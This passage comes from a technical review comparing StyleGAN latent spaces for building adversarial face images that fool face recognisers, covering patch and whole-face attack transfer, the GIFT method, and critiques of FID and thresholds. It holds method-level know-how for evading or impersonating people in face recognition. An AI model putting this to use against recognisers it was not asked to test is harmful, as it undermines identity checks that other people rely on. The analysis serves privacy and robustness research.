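| W | 0.193 | 0.373 | 16.7° | 0.166 | 49 |
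| W+ | 0.667 | 0.279 | 10.7° | 0.454 | 162 |
| e4e | 0.494 | 0.392 | 14.9° | 0.442 | 0.09 |
| W with pivotal tuning | 0.845 | 0.101 | 16.6° | 0.565 | 102 |

With pivotal tuning, a W code gives a much closer copy than an untuned W+ code and responds to the edit as strongly as any other W code. The table also shows that W+ copies score well above e4e's for identity before editing, but lose almost all of that lead after a 15-degree turn because W+ has low editability. These identity scores again depend on the recogniser, since Roich and colleagues' ArcFace measurements put e4e slightly below W (0.75 against 0.80).

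Tuning the generator nearly removes the difference in reconstruction between codes in W and W+, but the difference in editability remains. Mao and colleagues trained one encoder that moved from W to W+ during training and stopped there, and another that made the same move but then returned to W. They tuned the generator around each encoder's codes. Identity scores were almost the same, at 0.875 for the encoder that stopped in W+ and 0.866 for the one that returned to W, but the same edit turned the head by 14.7 degrees with the first and 22.2 degrees with the second.

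Readers of adversarial work can therefore no longer judge how good the starting copy was from the name of the space. Without tuning, a search in W may start from a face that barely matches its subject, but with tuning it may start from a better copy than W+ normally provides. Tuning also produces a different generator for each photograph, with a changed Jacobian, so the same step in W can change the picture differently than it would in the original model.

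### Newer encoders use feature maps and can edit them

Since 2024, encoders into F have reconstructed photographs more accurately than pivotal tuning. Bobkov and colleagues' StyleFeatureEditor stores the photograph in a 64 × 64 feature map and trains a second network to change that map whenever someone edits the picture. It applies the edit to the photograph's e4e code and computes the generator's feature maps before and after. The second network uses the difference between them to determine which parts of the 64 × 64 map to alter.

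*MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature map at the same depth with a smaller and faster encoder, trained entirely on generated faces and edited versions of them. On real portraits, the paper compares this encoder with earlier methods, including HyperStyle, which predicts small changes to the generator's weights, and Feature-Style, an encoder that uses a 16 × 16 map.

| Method | Where it stores the photograph | LPIPS | FID after an ageing edit | Seconds |
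|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | W+, close to W | 0.199 | 68.5 | 0.03 |
| pSp | W+ | 0.161 | 67.5 | 0.03 |
| HyperStyle | Style code and altered weights | 0.098 | 49.3 | 0.28 |
| Pivotal tuning | W and a tuned generator | 0.085 | 44.9 | 124 |
| Feature-Style | F, 16 × 16 map | 0.067 | 56.1 | 0.04 |
| MambaStyle | F, 64 × 64 map | 0.025 | 42.8 | 0.02 |
| StyleFeatureEditor | F, 64 × 64 map | 0.019 | 41.7 | 0.07 |

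Both papers describe the editing scores as the FID between edited photographs and the same photographs before editing, which would reward an edit that did nothing. The scores make more sense as a comparison with photographs of people who already have the attribute, because when Bobkov and colleagues removed the network that edits the feature map, the edits stopped working and the ageing score got worse, from 41.7 to 54.6. FID also favours low distortion, as it did with e4e, so part of the newer encoders' lead may come from copying the photographs more accurately.

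Removing that network also improved reconstruction slightly, lowering LPIPS from 0.019 to 0.016, so F still has a small trade-off between distortion and editability. A 64 × 64 map can hold the fine detail of a photograph and still allow edits if something changes the map along with the style vectors.

### Does an adversarial search need an editable code?

An editability test checks whether a known direction, usually one that researchers found in W or W+, still works at a new code. An adversarial search instead follows the recogniser's gradient, so it doesn't require knowing in advance which of the thousands of numbers in a feature map would change a particular feature, such as the height of an eyebrow.

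The tests also use large changes, such as turning a head by 15 degrees or adding glasses. An adversarial search may need much smaller changes. In F, the search can start from a closer copy of the photograph, so it can change the picture somewhat before the result is as far from the photograph as an unedited W copy. Small changes to a close copy could look natural even where a large edit would fail.

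Some editing failures in F are unrelated to naturalness. If a head-turning edit fails because a 16 × 16 map has replaced the layers it acts on, the images near that code may still be natural-looking faces. StyleFeatureEditor also shows that F contains realistic edited versions of a photograph, even when changing the style vectors alone does not produce them.

If a feature map reproduces the photograph but an ordinary change of style ruins the picture, the generator is far from the conditions it was trained for, and adversarial steps from there could ruin the picture too. StyleFeatureEditor learned its changes from examples of edited faces, whereas a recogniser's gradient does not favour natural faces. F is a good search space if pictures stay natural after steps along this gradient, which tests with a handful of known edits cannot measure.

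## Why would the choice of space affect transfer to unseen recognisers?

The gradient that guides the search comes only from the surrogate. It changes some features that most recognisers use, such as the shape of the eyebrows, and others that matter only to the surrogate. An image fools unseen recognisers only to the extent that the search has changed the shared features. The gradient passes back through the generator to reach the latent code, so the choice of space can affect how much the search changes shared features relative to surrogate-specific ones.

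Xiao and colleagues want a space with enough capacity to fool the surrogate and enough regularity that other recognisers respond to its images in much the same way. Pixel space has the most capacity possible but very little regularity. They therefore search the latent space of a generator trained on real faces, because they expect different recognisers to respond alike to changes that look like parts of a face.

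They tested this with patches rather than whole faces. A mask M, shaped like the frame of a pair of glasses, marks the pixels that may change, and the rest of the source photograph x_s stays as it was:

x = (1 − M) ⊙ x_s + M ⊙ G(s)

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and s is the latent code. For impersonation, the search minimises the squared distance between the surrogate's embeddings of x and of the target's photograph. The pixel-space version uses the same mask and objective but adjusts the colours inside the mask directly. The recognisers are ArcFace, FaceNet and CosFace, which is trained with a margin, much like ArcFace. Each uses the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy on 6,000 pairs from LFW.

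### Pixel patches overfit the surrogate

With ArcFace as the surrogate, Xiao and colleagues varied ε, the largest change allowed to any colour value. As ε grew, success on CosFace and FaceNet rose and then fell, peaking near 40 on a 255-step scale. A larger ε still allows every patch that a smaller one does, so the patches that transferred well were still available, but the search ended on others that worked better against ArcFace.

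The result also depended on the starting point. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, a pixel search that started from the source person's pixels fooled CosFace in 36.8% of pairs and FaceNet in 27.3%. Starting from the target's pixels raised the rates to 49.8% and 34.3%. Both versions fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, every time, so success on it did not predict which patches would transfer. However, ε limits the distance from the starting patch, so the two searches covered different patches. Xiao and colleagues answer that a search with no effective limit could reach both sets of patches, yet transferred worse than the search with ε = 40.

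Pasting the target's eye region onto the source photograph, with no optimisation, fooled CosFace in 37.0% of pairs and FaceNet in 30.0%, about as often as the pixel search that began with the source's pixels. Patches from a StyleGAN2 trained on faces fooled them more often than either method, in 58.3% and 46.3% of pairs.

Randomly resizing the picture at each step is a standard way to reduce overfitting. Combined with gradient smoothing, it raised the pixel search's success on CosFace from 31.0% to 36.8%. But random transformations lowered the generator search's success from 58.3% to 53.0%, which would make sense if the generator already prevents most of the overfitting.

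The generator's lead was larger in dodging, at 61.0% against 29.8% on CosFace and 93.8% against 70.5% on FaceNet. These figures may overstate the lead, because the paper lists ε = 255 for dodging, which is no limit, and in the impersonation test that setting transferred worse than ε = 40.

The exception is when FaceNet is the surrogate. Generator patches then impersonated the target on ArcFace in 27.5% of pairs and on CosFace in 24.5%, while pasting the target's eye region achieved 47.3% and 37.0%. The generator search had enough capacity, since it fooled FaceNet 90.3% of the time. A change can therefore look like part of a face and still work mainly on the surrogate, perhaps in this case because FaceNet relies on facial features that matter less to the other two recognisers.

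### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a picture consists of three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃). The surrogate's score is x₁ + 2x₂ and the unseen recogniser's score is x₁ + 2x₃. Both scores depend on x₁, but each also depends on a number that does not affect the other. The search takes one step of length 1 within the space being searched, in the direction that raises the surrogate's score fastest.

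| What the search can change | Surrogate's gain | Unseen recogniser's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three numbers (pixel space) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Only x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, and x₂ at half strength | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

In pixel space the step follows the surrogate's gradient, (1, 2, 0), so most of it goes into x₂, which has no effect on the unseen recogniser. In the bottom row, the generator's Jacobian J has columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0). The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg = (1, 1), so a step of length 1 changes the picture by (0.71, 0.35, 0). Because the generator makes x₂ harder to change, this step changes x₂ half as much as x₁, whereas the pixel-space step changes it twice as much.

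For any space and any small step, if g_s and g_u are the pixel gradients of the surrogate's and the unseen recogniser's scores,

unseen gain / surrogate gain = cos φ × ‖Jᵀg_u‖ / ‖Jᵀg_s‖

where φ is the angle between Jᵀg_s and Jᵀg_u. Regularity means that φ is small. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the same kind of angle between the pixel gradients of classifiers for handwritten digits. The better two models' gradients lined up, the more similar were the adversarial changes found against each of them. Alignment is only a relative guide, because transfer also depends on the size of the unseen model's gradient, which is the other factor in the formula. The models are fixed, but a different latent space has a different J and so a different φ.

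The capacity of the space matters when the attack has to pass a threshold. Suppose both recognisers make an error when their score rises by 1.5, and the generator cannot raise x₁ by more than 1. A search that can change only x₁ then fails on both recognisers, even though its steps transfer perfectly. If the search can also raise x₂ by 0.25, the surrogate's score rises by 1.5 and the surrogate makes an error, but the unseen recogniser's score rises by only 1. The extra capacity has produced a success that does not transfer, though it would have transferred if both recognisers had used the extra direction.

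The example is too simple to explain why the pixel patches became less successful beyond ε = 40. Its scores are linear, so a step that helps on the unseen recogniser always helps by the same amount, and transfer cannot fall, though it can be poor. For success to drop, the gradients must change direction as the picture changes, until later steps undo some of what earlier ones achieved on the unseen recognisers.

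### Results in Z, W, W+ and the noise maps

Xiao and colleagues compared the latent spaces of StyleGAN2 on 400 impersonation pairs from each dataset. They used the eyeglass-shaped patch, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The ratio in the table is the average success rate on the two unseen recognisers divided by the success rate on ArcFace.

| Dataset | Space | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet | Ratio |
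|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Z | 41.8% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 0.23 |
| | W | 95.8% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 0.45 |
| | W+ | 100% | 57.5% | 46.3% | 0.52 |
| | Noise maps | 20.8% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.23 |
| | W+ and noise maps | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 0.52 |
| LFW | Z | 40.5% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.26 |
| | W | 94.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 0.44 |
| | W+ | 100% | 49.3% | 38.3% | 0.44 |
| | Noise maps | 12.5% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 0.27 |
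| | W+ and noise maps | 100% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.45 |

The number of dimensions does not explain these results. W has no more dimensions than Z but was more than twice as successful on the surrogate. The noise maps have far more dimensions than W+ but did worst, presumably because they affect only fine details.

Z has the lowest ratio of the three code spaces, about half that of W, even though every code in Z produces a typical face, which might be expected to help transfer. This need not mean that changes in Z are less face-like. A patch that only just passes ArcFace's threshold can easily fall short on another recogniser, and a search that fails more often than it succeeds will probably produce many such patches. The ratio therefore depends on both regularity and capacity, and Z's low value may mostly reflect its lack of capacity.

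The search settings may also have put Z at a disadvantage. Every space got 100 steps with a step size of 0.01. The optimiser, Adam, typically changes a number by at most about the step size at each step, so few numbers can have moved by much more than 1, regardless of the space's normal range. A longer search in Z might have found more.

W+ transferred better than W on CelebA-HQ, by 9.8 points on CosFace and 8.0 on FaceNet. On LFW it was 6.3 points better on CosFace but 0.8 worse on FaceNet. With 400 pairs, two independent success rates near 50% must differ by about seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the advantage of W+ is fairly convincing on CelebA-HQ and uncertain on LFW. There is no sign that the extra freedom of W+ made the patches overfit ArcFace. All three recognisers seem to respond to at least some of the directions that W+ adds to W.

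### Generators trained on cars, or on nothing

In a more revealing experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept the search the same and changed what the generator had learned. They searched W+ and the noise maps in every case except ProGAN, an older face generator with only one latent space. The table gives impersonation results on CelebA-HQ.

| Generator | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
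| StyleGAN2, random weights | 26.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| ProGAN, trained on faces | 67.5% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| StyleGAN, trained on faces | 100% | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| StyleGAN2, trained on faces | 100% | 58.3% | 46.3% |

The car generator provides the best evidence that regularity matters separately from capacity. It has the same architecture as the face generator, and its patches fooled the surrogate almost as often but transferred only about a fifth as well. So restricting the search to a generator's output isn't enough by itself to make patches transfer well. The car patches even transferred worse than the pixel patches, though those had the advantage of starting from a real face and staying within 40 colour steps of it.

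Xiao and colleagues suggest that ProGAN did poorly because it lacks StyleGAN's style-based layers. But in their own comparison of spaces, StyleGAN2, which has those layers, fooled ArcFace in only 41.8% of pairs when searched through Z, fewer than ProGAN did. ProGAN's latent space, like Z, is the generator's random input, so the StyleGANs' advantage may come mainly from having W and W+ to search.

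Face-like changes can also have too little capacity. SemanticAdv, an earlier method, edits attributes such as hair colour by blending two feature maps inside a face-editing network. When Xiao and colleagues confined it to the eyeglass patch, it fooled ArcFace in 82% of 100 pairs, CosFace in 19% and FaceNet in 11%, even though they counted a pair as a success if editing any one attribute worked. Their own method fooled the same recognisers in 100%, 51% and 36% of pairs. SemanticAdv was built to make subtle changes to a whole face, so a small patch does not suit it.

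They repeated the experiment on photographs of objects, with a generator set to produce the target class. On ImageNet, with a square patch covering about 29% of the image, the pixel search fooled its surrogate every time but fooled each unseen classifier at most 1.2% of the time. The generator search fooled its surrogate 73.5% of the time and the unseen classifiers 6.6% to 25.1% of the time.

Some of that transfer is less impressive than it looks, because a face patch can fool an unseen recogniser by really looking like the target. Pictures of the target class that the generator produced without any search already fooled the unseen classifiers in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, such unsearched patches succeeded about three quarters of the time when they covered 56% of the image, and a person might well have given the same answer. Xiao and colleagues point out that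 their patches usually beat the pasted eye region, so the patches must do more than copy the target's features. But the pasted region's success shows that genuine resemblance can produce a good deal of transfer.

### Why recognisers might agree about natural faces

The argument for regularity assumes that separately trained recognisers respond to real faces in much the same way. In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested this on ten recognisers with different training data, architectures and training objectives. For each pair of recognisers, they fitted a matrix to convert one's embeddings into the other's, and compared the converted embeddings with native ones on verification images. At a false match rate of 1%, recognisers using only their own embeddings accepted 96% of same-person image pairs on average. When converted embeddings were compared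 with native ones, the figure was 95% with an unrestricted linear map and 91% with a rotation.

A rotation R preserves angles, so if f_u(x) ≈ R f_s(x) for two real faces, the unseen recogniser gives them nearly the same cosine similarity as the surrogate does. Changing one real face into another should then have nearly the same effect on both recognisers. The relation need not hold for a face covered in optimised pixel noise, because neither network was trained on such images. Even on real faces the agreement is imperfect, and many of the comparisons averaged several images of a person, which hides some of the differences.

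*TRS* (2021) makes a related theoretical argument. If two classifiers each misclassify at most a share r of ordinary images, they can disagree on at most 2r of them. The paper extends this agreement to adversarial images, provided the attack limits how far their distribution drifts from that of ordinary images. Searching a space of natural-looking images makes transfer more likely but cannot guarantee it, because the search can break this condition by selecting just those natural-looking images on which recognisers disagree.

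One common hypothesis is that adversarial examples fool models because they leave the data manifold, the set of natural images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold, but that searching a generator's latent code can find others that stay on it. Later papers disagree about how effective these are. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), they succeeded more often than examples off the manifold. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports only limited success from a latent search, and found that moving far enough could make a picture easier to classify. Differences in capacity between the latent spaces could explain the disagreement. Both 2022 papers mainly study errors by the model under attack, so they are more relevant to capacity than to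 transfer.

Staying natural may also matter more for impersonation than for dodging. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* that an image transfers to a chosen class if it moves into that class's distribution, but only has to leave its original class's distribution to cause an arbitrary error. They adjusted a surrogate classifier so that its gradient approximates the direction in which images become more or less typical of a class. This improved transfer in both cases, by as much as 40% in some tests. When they aimed for an arbitrary error, the images became less typical of ordinary photographs, according to a detector.

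For a dodging search, this suggests that Anna's picture can escape recognition by becoming either a natural picture of somebody else or a poor picture of anybody. A generator that produces only good faces rules out the poor pictures, which might reduce transfer. The eyeglass patches showed no such reduction, since the generator's advantage over the pixel search was larger in dodging than in impersonation, although the pixel search may have had an unfavourable setting.

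### Face-like changes, or just smooth ones?

Latent searches also tend to make smoother changes than pixel searches do, and this smoothness is a rival explanation for their transfer. Different networks may all be sensitive to broad, low-frequency patterns but respond differently to fine ones, whether or not the patterns look like anything recognisable.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) favour this explanation in *Latent Transfer Attack*. They searched the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images of any kind, not only faces. They tried to make an ImageNet classifier give any wrong answer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on an average of 89.9% of images across nine classifiers, including the surrogate, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier method. The lead was largest on transformers, which differ most from the surrogate,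 at 86.5% against 72.8%. They also measured the changes to the images and found them concentrated in low frequencies.

The comparison was not quite even, because the latent search had only a soft limit of 16 colour steps. Its average PSNR of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 20 steps, while a method that keeps strictly to 16 cannot score below 24 decibels. Part of the error comes from the autoencoder's imperfect copying, but some of the extra success could come from larger changes.

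One of their own tests also fits the low-frequency explanation poorly. When they blurred the latent change every ten steps, average success in a simpler version of the search fell from 96.8% to 82.0%. If only the smooth part of a change transferred, removing fine detail should have lowered success less. But blurring also weakens the whole change, so the test is inconclusive.

The altered images did not look natural. Eight volunteers took 19% of them for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean images, and more search steps improved transfer but worsened image quality. An attack can therefore transfer to unseen models without producing natural-looking images, at least when any wrong answer counts as success.

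Evidence from whole faces fits both explanations. The StyleGAN3 edits of Shapira and colleagues resembled ordinary changes of age, pose and lighting, and had transferability scores of 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on another dataset, well above a diffusion-based method's. But more than 90% of the energy of these edits was in low frequencies. The car generator's patches hardly transferred, which is harder to explain by smoothness because that generator can draw smooth shapes as well as a face generator can. A more direct test would restrict a pixel search to the frequencies that a latent search uses and measure how much of the difference in transfer remains.

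### What this suggests about F

Xiao and colleagues did not search F, and it is hard to predict how well F would transfer from their results in other spaces. Moving from W to W+ added freedom without harming transfer, but searching pixels directly, with complete freedom, led to overfitting. F allows more freedom than W+ and less than pixels. StyleGAN's later layers learned to generate faces, which should favour regularity, but a search in F can give them feature maps that the earlier layers would never produce.

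The extra directions of W+ and F may also be more valuable for whole-face searches than they were for their patches. The patch searches started from random codes and could use any features that fitted inside the mask. A search that starts from Anna's photograph can move only a short way before the picture stops looking like her, so it needs a space with many useful changes close to the starting code, which the added capacity of W+ and F could provide.

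The closest evidence on feature maps comes from a different task, using a classifier to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. In *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024) first search StyleGAN2's style vectors and then its feature maps, one block of layers after another. They check the results with a separate model, which plays much the same part as an unseen recogniser. In a test with 100 identities, that model recognised the intended person in 80.3% of reconstructions when they searched only the style vectors, and in 94.7% when they also searched the feature maps. FID also improved, from 43.6 to 37.5.

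In a small trial with ten identities, accuracy on the separate model peaked when the search covered three sets of feature maps. Qiu and colleagues explain that a search with fewer cannot reproduce the person well enough, while one that continues into later layers starts to fit details that matter only to the classifier under attack. Xiao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with pixels. This pattern suggests that F could transfer better than the style spaces, as long as the feature map is not too close to the finished picture. An important difference between the tasks is that a good reconstruction really does look like the intended person, so both models can classify it correctly, whereas an adversarial search has to find an image that both models misclassify in the same way.

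## What do direct comparisons of W, W+ and F show?

Li and colleagues seem to have run the only experiment comparing searches for adversarial faces in all three spaces. They conclude that F offers the best balance, because its images transfer well to unseen recognisers and have the best quality. F's lead in FID is large, but much of it probably comes from inversion rather than the search. Their finding that W+ transfers worse than W conflicts with the patch experiments of Xiao and colleagues.

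### How the method works

Li and colleagues call their method GIFT, short for "Guidance-Independent Adversarial Facial Images with Transferability". Earlier methods based on synthetic makeup needed a reference picture or a text prompt to guide the edit. GIFT needs only the photograph to protect, x, and a photograph of the target identity, t.

It starts by inverting x into F. Kang and colleagues' encoder estimates the code w*, and an optimiser then takes 1,200 steps to reduce

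‖x − G(w*)‖² + 10 ‖P(x) − P(G(w*))‖²

where P stands for the features that the LPIPS network computes. No recogniser is involved yet, so the result is simply a close copy of the photograph.

The adversarial search then changes the whole code to bring the picture closer to the target on several surrogates at once. With N surrogates f₁ to f_N, it reduces

L_adv = (1/N) Σₙ [1 − cos( fₙ(T(G(w*))), fₙ(t) )]

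T randomly resizes the picture and adds noise, and the search applies it with a fixed probability at each step. Averaging over surrogates favours changes that work on all of them. The transformations make it harder for the search to succeed with fine patterns that only work at one image size.

The search also includes the segmentation penalty L_sem, which preserves the layout of the face. L_sem is the cross-entropy between the region labels of the original and altered pictures. The full objective is L_adv + 0.01 L_sem, and the search takes 50 steps. In Li and colleagues' examples, the face no longer looks like the same person without this penalty.

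The penalty is quite weak. If L_sem is an average over pixels, as is usual, a value of 1 means the network assigns the correct region a probability of only about 37% at a typical pixel. Even a loss that high would add only 0.01 to the objective, the same as a 0.01 change in the average cosine similarity.

In the main experiment, which uses F, unseen recognisers matched the altered CelebA-HQ portraits to the target in 95.7% of cases for IRSE50, 92.5% for IR152, 91.9% for MobileFace and 63.5% for FaceNet.

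### The results by space

Li and colleagues compared the spaces using a StyleGAN2 trained on portrait photographs. They searched with one of the four recognisers as the surrogate and tested impersonation on the other three, at a nominal false match rate of 1%. The table gives the FID for each space, with one row per recogniser, presumably the one used as the surrogate.

| Recogniser | FID in W | FID in W+ | FID in F |
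|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 41.78 | 39.92 | 31.12 |
| IRSE50 | 42.51 | 39.99 | 31.13 |
| FaceNet | 41.49 | 39.91 | 31.42 |
| MobileFace | 42.80 | 40.05 | 31.15 |
| Average | 42.14 | 39.97 | 31.26 |

They show the success rates only as bar charts. By their reading, W transfers best, F also transfers well and W+ is the weakest. Without exact numbers, it is hard to say how much transferability someone would lose by choosing F over W.

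The paper contradicts itself about image quality. In the introduction, Li and colleagues write that W+ has lower image quality than both W and F. In their table, however, W+ has a better FID than W for every recogniser, and when they discuss the table, they describe W as the space with poor image quality.

The introduction could still be right about how the pictures look to people. Pictures that stay close to the originals get better FID scores, and when Tov and colleagues compared two encoders, human judges preferred the pictures from the one with the worse FID. But Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the three spaces, and the only measurements they give put W+ ahead of W.

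### Much of F's lead in FID probably comes from inversion

The reference set for FID here is almost certainly the original photographs. Adv-Makeup, an earlier method that alters only the area around the eyes, scores only 4.23 in the same paper, which would be very unlikely if the reference set showed other people. The FID of a GIFT image set therefore reflects both what was lost in inversion and what the search changed.

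Inversion seems to affect FID more than the search does. If the search raised FID much, different surrogate recognisers would probably raise it by different amounts, but within each space FID hardly depends on which surrogate the search targets. It varies by 0.30 in F and by only 0.14 in W+, while the gap between those two spaces is 8.7. The main GIFT experiment, which searches against several surrogates at once, has an FID of 31.19, almost the same as the average for single surrogates.

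This isn't proof, because all four surrogates could cause similar damage. But F also had a much better FID than W+ in Kang and colleagues' small inversion test, which involved no adversarial search.

A large inversion loss can also hide damage from the search. One part of FID is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets of pictures. If inversion shifts the average by a vector a and the search shifts it by a further vector b, this part becomes

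‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 a·b

Suppose a has length 6 and b has length 2, at right angles to a. Inversion alone then contributes 36 to the FID against the originals, and the search raises this to 40. The search would add 4 to a score that started at zero if the FID were measured against the inverted copies instead. If b pointed partly back towards the originals, the search could lower the FID against them.

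Li and colleagues' main text doesn't give the FID of the inverted photographs in each space before the search. It describes inversion only into F, so it is also unclear how good the inverted photographs in W and W+ were. A better inversion method for W, such as pivotal tuning, might remove much of F's lead.

Someone who only wants to protect a photograph may not care when the details were lost. The table is good evidence that this particular method produces pictures closer to the originals in F than in W or W+, but much weaker evidence that an adversarial search does less harm to naturalness in F.

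### Equal steps are not equal changes

The main text gives only one set of search settings, 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.002, and mentions no adjustment for the different spaces. Because the learning rate limits Adam's steps, no number in the latent code can change by much more than 0.1. The maximum distance the code can move therefore grows with the square root of how many numbers it contains.

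| Space | Numbers in the code | Greatest distance if each moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 512 | 2.3 |
| W+ | 9,216 | 9.6 |
| F, 8 × 8 map | about 41,000 | 20 |
| F, 16 × 16 map | about 138,000 | 37 |

These distances don't fairly measure how much the picture changes. A change of 0.1 may be large for a style vector and small for a feature map, or the reverse. A change in W also acts on all 18 layers at once. Written as a W+ code, the same change has a length of 9.6, which is the limit for W+.

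If two searches started from the same code, the W+ search could therefore reach every picture that the W search could, and many others. It should also reduce the loss on the surrogate faster at first. Suppose the loss falls by 3 for each unit that a certain style number rises in one layer, and by 1 for each unit that the same number drops in another. The W search has to change the number by the same amount in both layers, so raising it by a small amount η lowers the loss by 3η − η = 2η. The W+ search can raise it by η in the first layer and drop it by η in the second, which lowers the loss by 3η + η = 4η.

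The extra progress on the surrogate in W+ comes from giving the two layers different style vectors, which soon leads to combinations that did not occur in the generator's training. Recognisers may respond less consistently to the resulting images, which would explain why W+ could do better on the surrogate and still transfer worse.

But the two searches in Li and colleagues' experiment presumably started from different codes, because inverting a photograph into W+ normally gives a different code from inverting it into W. When a W+ code reproduces a photograph closely, changing the code also tends to alter the image less, as in Mao and colleagues' head-turning tests. With such short steps, the W+ search may have changed the faces less.

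The FID table fits this explanation. In W, the choice of surrogate recogniser changes FID by up to 1.31, about nine times as much as in W+. A likely reason is that the search altered the images more in W, so the choice of surrogate had a larger effect. If so, part of W's advantage in transfer comes from making larger changes to the images.

Shapira and colleagues control for this by limiting how far the code can move and reporting success at several limits, although they do not compare W, W+ and F. To compare the spaces, it would be better to limit how much the image changes, for example by its LPIPS distance from the inverted copy, because a distance of 2 in W is not comparable to a distance of 2 in F.

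### Why W+ did better with patches

Xiao and colleagues found that patches made using W+ transferred better than those made using W on one dataset and about equally well on the other. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, even though both studies used StyleGAN2 and tested impersonation. Several other differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The starting codes are probably the most important difference between the two experiments. Xiao and colleagues started their W+ search from random codes, while Li and colleagues started from codes made by inverting photographs, which had pushed them away from the codes the generator normally uses. If inverted W+ codes respond weakly to small steps, that would weaken the W+ search in Li and colleagues' experiment but not in Xiao and colleagues'.

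The patch search could also move each number by about 1 (100 steps of 0.01), ten times as far as in GIFT. A longer search can make more use of the extra freedom in W+. It can also overfit the surrogate more, but the patches showed no sign of that.

The generator has to reproduce the person only when the search covers the whole face, because a patch leaves the original photograph unchanged outside the mask. W reproduces people poorly, but the impersonation success rate doesn't reflect this, since it measures only whether the picture matches the target. W could therefore come first for transferability with pictures that had already stopped resembling their subjects after inversion.

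GIFT's additional objectives seem less likely to explain the conflict. The segmentation penalty could push a W+ search towards the fine layers, which can change colour and texture without moving any part of the face. A W search cannot favour those layers because it changes all layers together. But the penalty has so little weight that its effect is probably small. The random transformations might matter more, since they reduced transfer slightly in Xiao and colleagues' generator search, but there is no obvious reason they would harm W+ more than W.

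Every W code is also a valid W+ code, so a researcher could test these explanations by inverting each photograph into W and starting both searches from that code. If the images from W still transferred better when both searches changed the pictures by the same amount, the cause would be the space rather than the inversion.

### Would the ranking survive a different test?

The recognition thresholds add another uncertainty. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that GIFT's released attack code shrinks the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size, the case the copied thresholds fit worst. On CelebA-HQ, they measured false match rates of 1.5% to 8.9% for whole photographs at these thresholds, instead of the intended 1%. They did not rerun GIFT, and its released code includes no evaluation script.

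GIFT's own results also show match rates above the intended one. Before any editing, 3.8% of the CelebA-HQ photographs matched the target on IR152, 7.3% on IRSE50 and 12.7% on MobileFace. Only FaceNet, at 1.1%, was close to the intended rate. Some of the excess may come from the choice of target, since some faces resemble more people than others.

A threshold that is too low raises the success rate in every space, but not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose the pictures from one space have an average similarity of 0.21 to the target, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and those from another space average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If both follow a normal distribution, this is how often they would match the target on IR152:

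| Threshold | First space | Second space |
|---|---|---|
| 0.167 (copied) | 92% | 85% |
| 0.202 (recalibrated for whole photographs) | 61% | 73% |

The order reverses even though the pictures are the same. Reporting both the average similarity to the target and the success rate would show whether this happens with W and F.

The way photographs are prepared for the recogniser can also change how methods rank. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared four pixel-noise methods in dodging tests. TIP-IM, whose noise was designed for aligned crops, came last by 42 points when they shrank whole photographs, but was level with the others when they aligned and cropped the faces.

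Generated images may be less sensitive to such details. Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling points by half an output pixel. One pixel-noise method lost up to 55.5 percentage points, while two methods that use generative models to add makeup lost only 2.0 and 1.2. But F allows finer local changes than W, so the two spaces might not be equally robust.

Identification avoids the threshold problem because it only ranks the pictures in a gallery. Li and colleagues tested GIFT on 500 people, and the gallery held another photograph of each person and one of the target. On average, the target came first for 57.1% of the altered pictures and in the top five for 82.9%. Coming first is hard because the target has to rank above the subject's other photograph. But they report these results only for the final method, which uses F, and not for W or W+.

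In their main text, Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs for the comparison of spaces. If they used all 1,000 of their CelebA-HQ portraits, random variation from the choice of photographs should be fairly small. Two independent success rates near 50% would have to differ by about 4.4 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation, and testing the same photographs in each space would reduce that difference.

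The choice of target could add more variation. The 332 photographs in LADN, Shapira and colleagues' other dataset, share four targets, and some targets might suit a particular space better than others. Shapira and colleagues report 95% intervals from repeatedly resampling their image pairs. A comparison of spaces could resample the targets as well.

### Related experiments with feature maps

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the three-way comparison or added S to it. In the closest alternative, *StyleAdv*, Le and Carlsson (2024) compare changing a style code with changing the generator's feature maps. They encode each photograph with e4e, which gives a W+ code close to W, and subtract the resulting copy from the original. The residual shows the details that the copy lacks. A second encoder uses it to work out how to strengthen, weaken and shift the generator's feature maps,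 which restores many of those details.

The latent edit changes the style code, while the residual edit keeps the code fixed and changes the residual, which alters the feature maps indirectly. The residual edit gives control over where details appear, much as a search in F does, though it is not quite a search in F.

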